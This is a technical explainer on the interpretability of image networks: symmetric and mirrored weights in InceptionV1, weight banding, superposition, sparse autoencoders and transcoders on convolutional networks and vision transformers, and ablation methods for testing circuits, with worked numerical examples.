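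Rotated copies of a feature are common in the early layers of InceptionV1. In the middle layers they become less common, while mirrored pairs become quite frequent. This makes sense because edges and curves occur at every angle, whereas dogs and cars are usually upright but can face left or right. Copies of a feature at different sizes usually appear in different layers. For example, the network detects small circles in earlier layers than large ones.

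The symmetry is only approximate. Some families lack a member, and a unit's connections may differ slightly from its siblings'. A small square kernel can also be rotated exactly only in 90-degree steps. Olah and colleagues say they chose the four curve detectors in their clearest diagram, which are at right angles to each other, for their clean weights. Someone who understands one pathway of the dog-head circuit can therefore predict what the other should look like, but still has to check that prediction.

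Some evidence suggests that these families are not just a result of researchers noticing the units that fit a pattern. Olah and colleagues built a new model in which half of the units had 16 rotated copies, and trained it on ImageNet. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but it learned counterparts of several families they had already identified in InceptionV1, including curve, boundary and fur detectors.

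In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) automated the search for families in mixed3b. Her method takes an image and 31 rotated or mirrored versions of it, and learns to express the activations for all 32 as a sum of a limited number of features. Each feature has a block of numbers for each version. Comparing the blocks within a feature reveals its symmetry. A curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matches after half a turn. Comparing different features after rearranging their blocks reveals which are rotated or mirrored copies of each other.

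The resulting clusters largely matched the families that the Circuits team had found by hand. This match is more informative than the fact that rotated copies cluster together, because the comparison treats such copies as similar by design. The method works on activations, so it can suggest which kernels to compare but can't show that they match.

### How nearly ordinary networks have mirrored weights

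A few well-chosen circuits can't show whether whole networks follow the mirror formula. Bökman and Kahl tested this in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) by mirroring every kernel in a trained network. If each unit has an exact mirrored partner or is its own partner, the mirrored network is the original with its units in a different order. They reordered the mirrored network's units to match the original as well as possible, averaged the weights of the two networks, and measured the accuracy of the result. If the symmetry and the matching were both perfect, the averaged network would be identical to the original.

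For ResNet50, a convolutional network from 2015, the results on ImageNet were as follows. The averages include a correction that rescales each channel.

| Training method | Original | Mirrored kernels | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older standard method | 76.1% | 74.6% | 72.5% |
| Newer standard method | 80.3% | 80.3% | 75.9% |
| Older method with a penalty for treating mirrored images differently | 75.4% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
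| DINO, which trains without category labels | 75.3% | 74.4% | 62.4% |

Averaging reduces performance by about 3 percentage points with one standard method and 4 with the other. Averaging two separately trained ResNet50 networks reduces it by about 20 points, even after reordering. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce weights that are fairly close to mirror symmetry, and an explicit penalty brings them closer.

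DINO's results are harder to explain. By Bökman and Kahl's measure, its outputs for mirrored images differ less than those of the network trained with the older standard method, yet averaging damages it far more. Its weights may have a less regular structure, or the matching procedure may have failed to find the right partners, as it sometimes does even in networks where the partners are known.

The original and the mirrored network can differ in accuracy because some convolutions in ResNet50 move two cells at a time. They start at the left edge and, when the image width is even, don't quite reach the right edge. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the kernels then meet the zeros added around the border only at the top and left, and become lopsided to compensate. Training on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224 reduces the problem.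 A left-right or up-down difference in such a layer may therefore have nothing to do with parts. This is less of a concern for the dog-head and car circuits, because the kernels in InceptionV1's modules move one cell at a time.

Alsallakh and colleagues also averaged all the kernels in each layer. In networks trained to classify photographs, the average was usually close to symmetric about its centre in every layer but the first, although individual units favour particular directions. The kernels can still encode part layouts, because opposite preferences can cancel in the average. In the constructed car unit, the window kernel's top row adds up to 4 and its bottom row to −3, while the wheel kernel's top row adds up to −3 and its bottom row to 4, so their average has the same total in both rows.

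Studies of rotation can seem to disagree because they use different definitions. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) concludes that convolutional networks trained on rotated handwritten digits did not learn equivariant layers.

That conclusion applies to a measure that requires each activation map to rotate in place, with no exchange between channels. The ten curve detectors would fail this test because rotating a curve moves the activation to another detector.

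Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allowed for such exchanges by comparing each rotated map with every channel in the layer and keeping the best match. In a small network trained on digits, the early and middle layers scored much higher when exchanges were counted, so these layers contained more rotated copies than units that were themselves rotationally symmetric. Choosing the best of many matches raises the score somewhat even by chance. The score fell with depth until the final pooling, much as rotated copies become rarer after the early layers of InceptionV1.

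### When a symmetric network must have symmetric layers

A network can give the same answer for every image and its mirror image even if its individual layers are not symmetric. Bökman and Kahl give a minimal example with two inputs. The first layer uses only the left input, so it is not symmetric. The second layer multiplies the result by zero, so swapping the inputs does not change the output.

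A proof from January 2026 establishes when cases like this are the only exceptions. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, consider a network with weights θ that satisfies

$$f(g \cdot x;\, \theta) = g \cdot f(x;\, \theta)$$

for every input x and every transformation g in a group. They prove that each layer is then equivariant under some transformation of the hidden activations, given two further assumptions:

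- The weights are *weakly identifiable*. After removing inactive and duplicate units, any other weights that compute the same function differ only by changes that one layer makes and the next undoes, such as reordering the units.
- Transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights of the first layer, and a similar condition holds for the output. For convolutional networks, where a rotation or reflection also acts on every hidden map, a more general version of this condition is enough.

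A convolutional classifier that gives the same output for an image and its mirror image still computes the same function after all its kernels are mirrored, because the mirrored network's output for an image is the original network's output for the mirror image. By the first assumption, the two networks' weights can then differ only by a reordering of units or a similar change. Mirroring every kernel is therefore equivalent to exchanging units, which gives the mirror formula.

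Bökman and Kahl show that the only invertible linear changes to the input of a ReLU layer that produce a linear change in its output are reorderings of the units combined with positive rescaling. In a layer that is symmetric under mirroring, each unit must therefore have exactly one mirrored partner, which may be itself.

The theorem does not settle the matter for InceptionV1, for two reasons. The network is only approximately symmetric, and the theorem requires exact symmetry for every input. More importantly, nobody has proved in general that deep ReLU networks are identifiable. One obstacle is that

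$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$$

so a pair of units can pass a signal on unchanged, and different sets of weights can then compute the same function without being reorderings of each other.

Shahverdi and colleagues saw this difference in small fully connected networks. With the activation function tanh, for which identifiability is proven, the first layer encoded the symmetry in filters that were symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with the sign reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that allows the same bypass, many filters in a network trained to reproduce its input were instead paired with their negatives. The theorem makes mirrored pathways less surprising, but the evidence that InceptionV1 has them comes from its weights.

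### Horizontal bands in the last layers

The sky is usually at the top of an image and the ground at the bottom, and the horizontal bands in InceptionV1's last kernels seem to reflect this. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) reports that the bands were so uniform that the Circuits team first took them for a bug.

"Weight Banding" reports horizontal bands in the final convolutional weights of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, all of which pool over positions before their fully connected layers. AlexNet, which lacks this pooling step, had no bands. Its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, and these vary strongly with height in the image.

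To find the cause, Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network with six groups of convolutions. A global average then reduced its last 7×7 maps to 512 numbers, which fed a final layer with 1,001 outputs. They changed one thing at a time and retrained the network:

| Change | Kernels after training | Weights in the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Horizontal bands in the last layer, and usually in the two before it | About 0.5 million |
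| Training images rotated by 90° | Vertical bands | About 0.5 million |
| No global average pooling | No bands | About 25 million (49 times as many) |
| Averaging along each row only | No bands in the last layer, but clear bands in the layer before it | About 3.6 million (7 times as many) |

The rotated images show that the stripes' direction comes from the data, not from a software fault that always produces horizontal stripes. Removing the pooling shows that the architecture matters too, but that network also overfitted its training images, so pooling was not the only difference.

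Petrov and colleagues retrained the three standard networks from scratch. Rotating the images rotated the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 kept its bands and its kernels looked much the same.

They hypothesize that the bands preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy. A toy example shows how they could do this. The top half of an image activates a sky detector and the bottom half activates a grass detector. The average of each map is 0.5, and turning the image upside down leaves both averages unchanged. A unit in the next layer has a weight of 1 for sky just above its centre, a weight of 1 for grass just below, and a bias of −1. It fires where sky is directly above grass and nowhere in the inverted image, so its average after pooling still distinguishes the two arrangements.

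The network that averaged along rows fits this hypothesis less well. Its final layer received a separate value for each row, so it no longer needed bands to recover vertical position, yet clear bands appeared one layer earlier. This surprised Petrov and colleagues, who did not explain it. Together with the VGG19 result, it suggests that the final pooling is an important cause of banding but not the only one.

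### Vertical position and the layout of a car

Retraining the network without the pooling would test whether the car unit's layout is a by-product of banding. If it is, the layout should disappear along with the bands. If the layout instead encodes how cars are built, a car detector in the retrained network should still have windows above wheels. Retraining on rotated images would not distinguish these explanations, because a network trained on sideways cars should learn windows beside wheels under either explanation.

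Mixed4c and mixed5b also differ in scale. A gap between windows and wheels that spans two and a half kernel rows in mixed4c spans only one and a quarter in mixed5b, and less than one if the car is half the size. The kernels in mixed5b, the last module, are therefore too coarse to place windows and wheels accurately, though they suit larger arrangements such as a car above a road.

In the dog-head circuit, a head-with-neck unit has positive weights for a head on one side only. Horizontal bands cannot explain this, because they hardly vary from left to right.

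Bands and part layouts both concern relative position, but a network can also encode where something is in the image. Weight sharing would prevent this if images had no borders. Near a border, filters also take in padding, artificial values beyond the edge that are usually zeros, and later layers can spread this information inwards. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether such information can survive global average pooling. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the cell. It was correct every time, even when the grid had 49 cells.

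The network did this by using different channels for different places. When Islam and colleagues trained a version that randomly shuffled the pooled channels before the final layer, accuracy on the 49-cell grid fell to 21%. Accuracy at naming the object in the photograph fell much less, from 82% to 70%. The task rewarded the network for encoding location, so these figures show that location information can survive pooling, but not how much of it an ordinary classifier uses.

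If cars usually appeared at the same height in photographs, a unit that encodes absolute position could be mistaken for a car detector that encodes the layout of the parts. Moving the whole car up or down would change the strength of that unit's activation. A unit that encodes only the layout would respond about as strongly as before, as long as the car stayed clear of the image borders.

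## Reading weights when one neuron carries several features

Olah and colleagues found that mixed4c has a car unit, but the next module, mixed4d, spreads the car feature over several units that seem to respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. A kernel from one of these dog units to the following module multiplies activations that can come from a dog or from part of the car signal, so the label "dog detector" doesn't fully explain the kernel's weights.

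A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated things. In *superposition*, a network stores a feature across many units that it also uses for other features. The car circuit is evidence that polysemantic units don't simply result from a failure to learn the difference between cars and dogs, because the earlier layer mixed4c had already separated them. Olah and colleagues think that sharing units lets a layer represent more features than it has units.

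### Two features in four units

Suppose that a layer has four units, A to D. A dog activates A alone, and a car activates all four units at half strength. The two features then have the directions

$$d = (1, 0, 0, 0), \qquad c = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$$

If x_dog and x_car are the strengths of the two features at some position, the activations there are h = x_car c + x_dog d. A later unit can detect cars by using c as its weights, which gives it the total

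$$c \cdot h = x_{\text{car}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{dog}}$$

A car gives 1 and a dog gives 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 (a bias of −0.6) separates them.

| Input | Activations of A, B, C, D | Total before bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car at half strength | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car at half strength with a dog | 1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
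| Dog at double strength | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Car with a dog | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The threshold works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together and the dog signal is not unusually strong. When both appear, the dog signal makes a faint car look like a clear one.

With only two features, the later unit could avoid the problem by ignoring A. The weights (0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3) give 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. But if four units carry five or more features, at least one feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others, and the later unit can't detect that feature without also responding to some of the others, whatever its weights.

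Features interfere less when there are more units. If each feature uses 20 out of 500 units at equal strength, two features chosen at random share 0.8 units on average, so a dog adds about 4% to the total for cars. The number of directions that overlap this little grows exponentially with the number of units, while the number with no overlap cannexceed the number of units. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so any two features that share a unit overlap at least slightly.

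### Kernels that combine several features

Unit A's activation in this example is x_dog + 0.5 x_car, so each weight in a kernel from A concerns both animals and vehicles. The weight for cars at a given offset depends on all four kernels:

$$K_{\text{car}}(i,j) = \sum_m c_m\,K_m(i,j)$$

Suppose that a later unit has the following weights above and below its centre.

| Position | Weights for A, B, C, D | Weight for dogs | Weight for cars |
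|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Below | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The kernel from A has the same weight above and below, so someone who had labelled A a dog detector would correctly conclude that the unit responds equally to dogs in either position. They would miss that a car raises the unit's total only when the car is above, because that preference appears only when the four kernels are combined.

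The polysemantic unit mixed4e 55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature, though they might have some subtle property in common. Mixed4e 55 differs from a unit that responds to dog heads in either pose, because both poses are views of the same thing.

A later unit that detected whole cats should have positive weights for a face above its centre and for legs below. Because mixed4e 55 responds to both cat faces and cat legs, the unit's kernel from it would be positive in both places and would seem to encode almost nothing about vertical position. Mixed4e 55 also responds to the fronts of cars, so the unit would treat a car front as evidence for a cat unless other inputs cancelled this.

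If two connected neurons each have five meanings, their kernel combines 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues therefore called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their project. They hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into purer features.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for this is now the *sparse autoencoder*, a small model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In a convolutional network, the autoencoder takes the activations of all units at one grid position, x, and approximates them as

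$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each d_i is a learned direction, f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, which cannot be negative, and b is a constant. An *encoder* computes the feature activations from x, and a *decoder* multiplies them by the directions. For directions of length 1, a standard training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where x̂ is the approximation. The second term penalises the total feature activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions instead keep only the k largest feature activations and set the rest to zero.

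The penalty helps choose between different ways of writing the same activations. The car's activations (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can be written as one unit of the car direction, or as 0.5 of the dog direction plus 0.87 of a direction that spreads equally over B, C and D. Both are exact, but the total feature activation is 1 for the first and 1.37 for the second, so training favours a car feature.

Once both layers have learned features, a researcher can combine the original kernels into a kernel between features. Let d_s be the direction of feature s in the earlier layer and e_t the encoder's weights for feature t in the later layer. If K_mu is the kernel from earlier unit m to later unit u, then

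$$K_{s \to t}(i,j) = \sum_u \sum_m e_{t,u}\,K_{mu}(i,j)\,d_{s,m}$$

The result still has one weight for each offset, so it can show an arrangement such as windows above wheels, as a kernel between units can. Olah and colleagues give the same kind of formula in their glossary, with a single direction for each feature. The formula leaves out the ReLU of the later units, so it has the same weakness as the products used to get past a bottleneck.

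### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to InceptionV1, the network that the Circuits project had studied. She trained autoencoders on its first five layers, up to mixed3b, with about 5 billion activation vectors per layer. Most positions in a photograph produce small activations, so she sampled strong ones more often. The autoencoder for mixed3b had eight times as many features as the layer had units.

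The curve detectors in that layer had gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton found features that closely matched the known curve units and others that responded to the missing orientations. She tested both groups with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the Circuits team had done. This matters for the symmetry of the weights because a rotated copy that seems to be missing from a family may exist as a combination of units.

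Some polysemantic units also split into simpler features. Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature's maximum activation fell and the other two features' maximum activations rose.

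Another unit, mixed3b 376, responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side. It split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature with the same orientation. A positive weight from this unit could therefore be evidence of any boundary or only of a furry one, and the two would suggest different layouts for the object. Gorton called her work a very early report, and she chose examples instead of measuring how often such splits succeed.

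She had at first trained the mixed3b autoencoder only on the 5×5 branch, expecting each feature to stay in one branch. A later experiment on the whole layer found no feature that lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated features, which included curve detectors, had about 80% of their positive weights there. Others had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread across branches.

A feature spread across branches has an incoming kernel made of grids of different sizes. Suppose it combines one unit from each of the 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 branches equally, and every incoming weight of these units is 1. The weights along the middle row of the combined kernel are then (1, 2, 3, 2, 1). The feature responds most to a part at its centre, but this preference comes from the sizes of the kernels and isn't evidence of where the part belongs on an object. Comparing the kernel with those of unrelated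 features spread over the branches in a similar way would help to expose such a pattern.

Work on the later layers studies features closer to object parts such as wheels, windows and heads. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on each whole module from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 32 features active at a time and 16 times as many features as units. Bozoukov found mostly animal features in the 5×5 branches from mixed4b onwards, including animals facing left or right and animals on one side of the picture. Colour features in mixed4d tended to use the 1×1 branch, which suits them because a colour has no parts to arrange.

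One of his circuits resembles the dog-head circuit. Two mixed4b features, for animals facing left and right, both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which feeds mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. To find these connections, he removed an activation vector related to one feature, looked for the most affected vector in the next layer and matched it to a feature. This method can show that a connection exists, but it doesn't produce a kernel, so it doesn't show whether the left- and right-facing features have mirrored weights.

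Bozoukov regards the animal-face feature as specialised because about 40% of its direction's length (norm) lies in the 5×5 branch. That is only slightly more than an even spread would give. The branch has 64 of the 512 units in mixed4c, so a direction spread evenly over all 512 would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its length there. If the 40% refers to squared length, the evidence is stronger, because an even spread would put only 12.5% in the branch.

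Gorton also explored mixed5b, the last module, in a 2024 blog post. According to Bozoukov, she found interpretable features within polysemantic units there and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. The horizontal bands in mixed5b's kernels limit what such a circuit can show about layout. A kernel between features is a weighted sum of kernels between units, so if the weights in each unit kernel are constant from left to right, the weights in the sum are too.

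### Weights and positions in vision transformers

Researchers mainly used language models to develop methods for tracing connections between learned features, and some have recently applied these methods to vision transformers. A vision transformer keeps a vector of activations for each image patch. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. The *attention* step moves information between patches, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) step processes each patch separately, using the same weights for every patch.

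In its simplest form, attention adds the following to patch x:

$$o(x) = \sum_y \alpha(x,y)\,V\,h(y)$$

Here h(y) is the vector at patch y, and the matrix V is fixed after training and shared by all pairs of patches. The coefficients α(x, y) are shares that add up to 1. The network computes them for each image by scoring how well the contents of patches x and y match. A convolution's weight for "one cell below" is fixed, whereas the attention share of a patch below can change from image to image.

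Attention can still encode a layout, because each patch's vector begins with a code for its location and the scores can depend on that code. Suppose that a patch at the centre of a car gives a score of 2 to the patch below and 0 to the patch above. The standard formula for turning scores into shares then gives

$$\alpha_{\text{below}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88, \qquad \alpha_{\text{above}} \approx 0.12$$

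With the window above and the wheel below, the centre receives 88% wheel and 12% window. Turning the car upside down reverses these shares, and a later feature can detect the difference. If both scores were equal, the centre would receive half of each either way. The matrix V is identical in all these cases, so reading only V would miss the layout. The scores also come from fixed weights, but their effect depends on what the patches contain.

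Trained vision transformers have features for location. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled 6,600 features by hand. In early layers, some features responded to particular rows, columns or single patches. In deeper layers, the location features covered broader areas, probably because attention had mixed information across patches.

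One of their circuits concerns the arrangement of an object more directly, through a layer 3 feature that responds to the object's left side. This feature's inputs include a broad location feature in layer 1, which gets input from sharper ones in layer 0. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that location features help the network represent how objects are laid out. In InceptionV1, a single kernel weight encodes both an offset and a type of part, whereas here the location is a separate feature that has to be combined with the evidence for the object at some later step.

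The patch grid also affects what early features can detect. A first-layer feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fitted within one patch, so a small shift of the object could change which parts the early layers detect.

### Reading concept weights in a vision transformer

The work closest to reading weights off the network is Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They used *cross-layer transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing the input. In a cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of the MLP in its own layer and in every later one:

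$$z^l = \phi(W^l_{\text{enc}}\,x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W^{l' \to l}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{l'}$$

The input to the MLP in layer l is x^l, and φ sets weak features to zero, leaving the sparse activations z^l. The weight from feature s to a later feature t is then

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two features, and the angle brackets denote the sum of products of matching entries. It measures how well what s adds to the residual stream matches what t responds to, and it is the same for every image.

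Many of these weights are misleading, because all features write to the same residual stream, and one can have a large weight to another that hardly ever fires with it. In 2025, Olah and colleagues described these interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a network in general. To reduce this interference, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by the probability that both features are active. A weight of 3 between features that fire together 0.1% of the time becomes 0.003, while a weight of 0.5 between features that fire together 10% of the time becomes 0.05.

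This correction can hide negative weights that matter for layout. If a negative weight keeps a car feature off when wheels are in the wrong place, wheels there will rarely coincide with an active car feature, so the weight's corrected value will be close to zero, however important it is. The corrected weights also depend on the images used to estimate the probabilities, so they are not purely a property of the network.

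To test their weights, Chen and colleagues took the ten earlier features with the largest weights for a category and fixed their activations at the average value. They did this for 50 random ImageNet categories in three networks: CLIP, trained on images with captions; DINO, trained without labels; and a transformer trained on category labels.

| Features replaced by their average | CLIP accuracy | DINO accuracy | Label-trained accuracy |
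|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random features | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Ten largest by original weight | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Ten largest by co-activation alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Ten largest by corrected weight | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The features selected with the corrected weights were the most important ones in all three networks, and the effect on CLIP was large. The result for DINO is less convincing because replacing these features lowered its accuracy by only 5 percentage points more than replacing those selected with the original weights, while replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points.

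They also used transcoder features to remove a known shortcut. A bird classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land, because its training photographs usually showed them on water. Averaging out features that appeared in the circuit for only one kind of background raised this to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder raised waterbird accuracy to only 53%. Transcoders therefore seem to capture more of what the network uses, although this experiment tested backgrounds, not the arrangement of a bird's parts.

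Chen and colleagues trace which features contributed to the result for individual images. Their circuit for a photograph of a school bus goes from colours and textures to wheels and windows, and then to vehicles and school buses. It looks much like the car circuit in InceptionV1, but they add up each feature's connections over all patches to keep the diagram small. The diagram therefore shows that wheels contributed to "school bus", but not where they were.

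Their general weights have a similar gap. These weights mostly describe the MLPs, which process one patch at a time, and capture attention only indirectly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each connection corresponds to a 1×1 kernel in a convolutional network. Recovering the layout would require keeping the patches separate and explaining the attention scores that connect them.

Kim and colleagues also average over patches and leave most of how attention works out of their circuits. Still, learned features gave better circuits than units. Kim and colleagues measured how much of a category's score remained when only the circuit was left working, averaged over circuits of different sizes. For the label-trained transformer, 94.1% remained with features and 61.4% with units. For CLIP, 82.3% remained with features and 32.4% with units.

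Labels for learned features need as much care as labels for units. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to trace how networks connect abstract labels such as "angry" to concrete features such as fire. For each image, they kept only the feature labels that matched something an AI annotator had found there. A feature for both red and circles is therefore labeled only "red" if the image contains no circle. This makes each diagram easier to read but hides that the feature, and every fixed weight attached to it, still concerns both.

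### How much the features depend on the autoencoder

A network's own units are fixed once its training ends, but the features an autoencoder finds in it also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer, changing only the random seed. When the features from two runs were matched as well as possible, the average cosine similarity between their directions was around 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

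The paper suggests, as a rough interpretation, that half the features reappear when the seed changes and the other half are new. But the average would be the same if every feature had changed to a similarity of 0.5. The difference matters for reading kernels because a researcher could keep the recurring features in the first case, while no feature would have a stable kernel in the second.

Suppose feature s has a weight of 2 above the centre and 0 below, while a perpendicular direction has 0 above and 2 below. A direction with a similarity of 0.5 to s can be 0.5 of s plus 0.87 of the perpendicular direction, which gives it weights of 1 above and 1.7 below. The second run would then reverse the apparent layout, even though the network's own weights had not changed.

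The problem may be milder in convolutional networks. *FaCT* (2025) reports similarities between runs of 0.76 for an earlier block of DenseNet-121 and 0.70 for a later one. These runs differed in how many features could be active at once, so the figures are not exactly comparable with those from runs that differ only in their seed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even when the directions are fairly stable, the feature activations often are not. A kernel could therefore stay the same while the photographs used to label it changed.

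One proposed remedy is to solve for the best sparse description of each sample during training, instead of having an encoder estimate it in one step. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that this makes features much more consistent between runs on both vision and language models. The method also recovered almost all the known features in artificial data. Consistency lets others reproduce a reading, but features that the network does not use can also be consistent between runs.

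The sparsity penalty itself can create such features. If cars and dogs often appeared together in the four-unit example, describing both would take a total activation of 2 with separate features but only 1.73 with a single "car and dog" feature, because the combined direction c + d has a length of √3. The autoencoder could learn the combined feature even if later layers treat cars and dogs separately. The set of features therefore depends partly on the penalty strength the researcher chooses. For example, Gorton's double-curve feature shrank as the penalty grew.

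The approximation also leaves an error. If ε is the part of the activations that the features miss, a later unit still receives

$$\sum_m \sum_{(i,j)} K_m(i,j)\,\varepsilon_m(x+i,\,y+j)$$

and no kernel between features accounts for it. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. At 15%, the typical error is 39% as long as the typical deviation of the activations from their mean, since √0.15 is about 0.39. Their circuit for the left side of an object includes one of these error terms as an input, alongside the location features, so part of what tells the network where the object's left side is remains unlabelled.

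## Testing a circuit by ablation, weight editing and rebuilding

Someone who has interpreted a kernel correctly should be able to predict how editing it will change the unit's response. Olah and colleagues argue that such predictions make claims about circuits falsifiable. Researchers can test them by removing part of a network (*ablation*), changing its weights, or writing a replacement from scratch and comparing it with the original.

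### What to put in place of a removed channel

The layers after an ablated channel still need a number to multiply by their weights, so the experimenter has to choose one.

- *Zero ablation* sets all of the channel's activations to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets them to the channel's average over many images.
- *Resampling ablation* replaces them with the activations that the channel has for a different image.

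A wheel unit outputs zero at most positions, but zero can be far outside another channel's normal range. Suppose a channel's activation a always lies between 4 and 6, and a later unit computes ReLU(a + w − 5), where w is the evidence for a window. Since a is about 5, the output is roughly w. Setting a to zero leaves w − 5, so the unit stays off unless w exceeds 5. The channel would then seem essential for detecting windows, although it acts as little more than a constant. Mean ablation sets a to about 5 and barely changes the output.

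Mean ablation is less suitable for channels that are rarely active. If a wheel unit has an activation of 50 at 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.5. Mean ablation then sets it to 0.5 at every position, a pattern no photograph produces. A later unit with a 5×5 kernel of ones would receive a total of 12.5 from this channel, even where the image has no wheel.

Resampling uses only values that the channel has for real images, but it can combine one photograph's wheels with another's windows. The result also depends on which image supplies the replacement values. If that image also shows a car with wheels in nearly the same place, the ablation removes hardly anything.

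### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a circuit tests whether it is *necessary*, and removing everything else tests whether it is *sufficient*. Let N be all the components of the network, C the circuit, and M(S) the network's performance when only the components in S work normally. The two properties are then

$$\text{necessity: } M(N \setminus C) \ll M(N), \qquad \text{sufficiency: } M(C) \approx M(N)$$

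A circuit can be necessary or sufficient for a response without being both. In the constructed car unit, the window channel is necessary for the response to an ordinary car but not sufficient, because a single window of normal strength doesn't activate the unit. If a network has two interchangeable wheel channels and needs only one, neither is necessary.

A circuit is *faithful* to the extent that it reproduces what the full network does. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a common formal version, which requires that

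$$M(N) - M(C) \le \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance ε. This condition limits only how much worse the circuit may be. A circuit that classifies images far more accurately than the full network also satisfies it, even though the two must then disagree on many images.

### Why removing the wheel channel does not test layout

For an upright car, the constructed car unit receives 2 from the window and 4 from the wheels. Adding the bias of −4 gives an activation of 2. If the wheel channel is zero, the total is −2 and the activation is 0.

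A position-blind unit with the same bias and a weight of 2 at every position of both kernels also has an activation of 2 for an upright car, which also falls to 0 without the wheel channel. The ablation shows that both units depend on wheels, but it can't distinguish the unit that requires them below the windows from the one that activates wherever they are.

To test the layout, the experimenter has to change the positions of the weights while keeping their values. One way is to turn each kernel upside down:

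$$K^{\text{flip}}_c(i,j) = K_c(i,-j)$$

A second edit shuffles the positions within each kernel at random. A third replaces every weight with its kernel's mean, which removes the layout altogether. The table gives the predicted activations for both units. An inverted car has its window at bottom centre and its wheels at the top corners.

| Edit | Constructed unit, upright car | Constructed unit, inverted car | Position-blind unit, either car |
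|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheel channel set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both kernels upside down | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the wheel kernel upside down | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each kernel shuffled separately, average result | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Each weight replaced by its kernel's mean | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After the flip, the window of an upright car contributes −1 and its wheels −2, so the total is −1 − 2 − 4 = −7. The total for the inverted car is 2 + 4 − 4 = 2. An experimenter can use upright cars for most of the comparison, which avoids the problems with photographs of inverted cars.

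Flipping only the wheel kernel leads to a more specific prediction. The unit should not respond to either car, but should have an activation of 2 for a window at top centre with wheels at both top corners. Someone who knew only that the unit is sensitive to its weights would have no reason to expect this.

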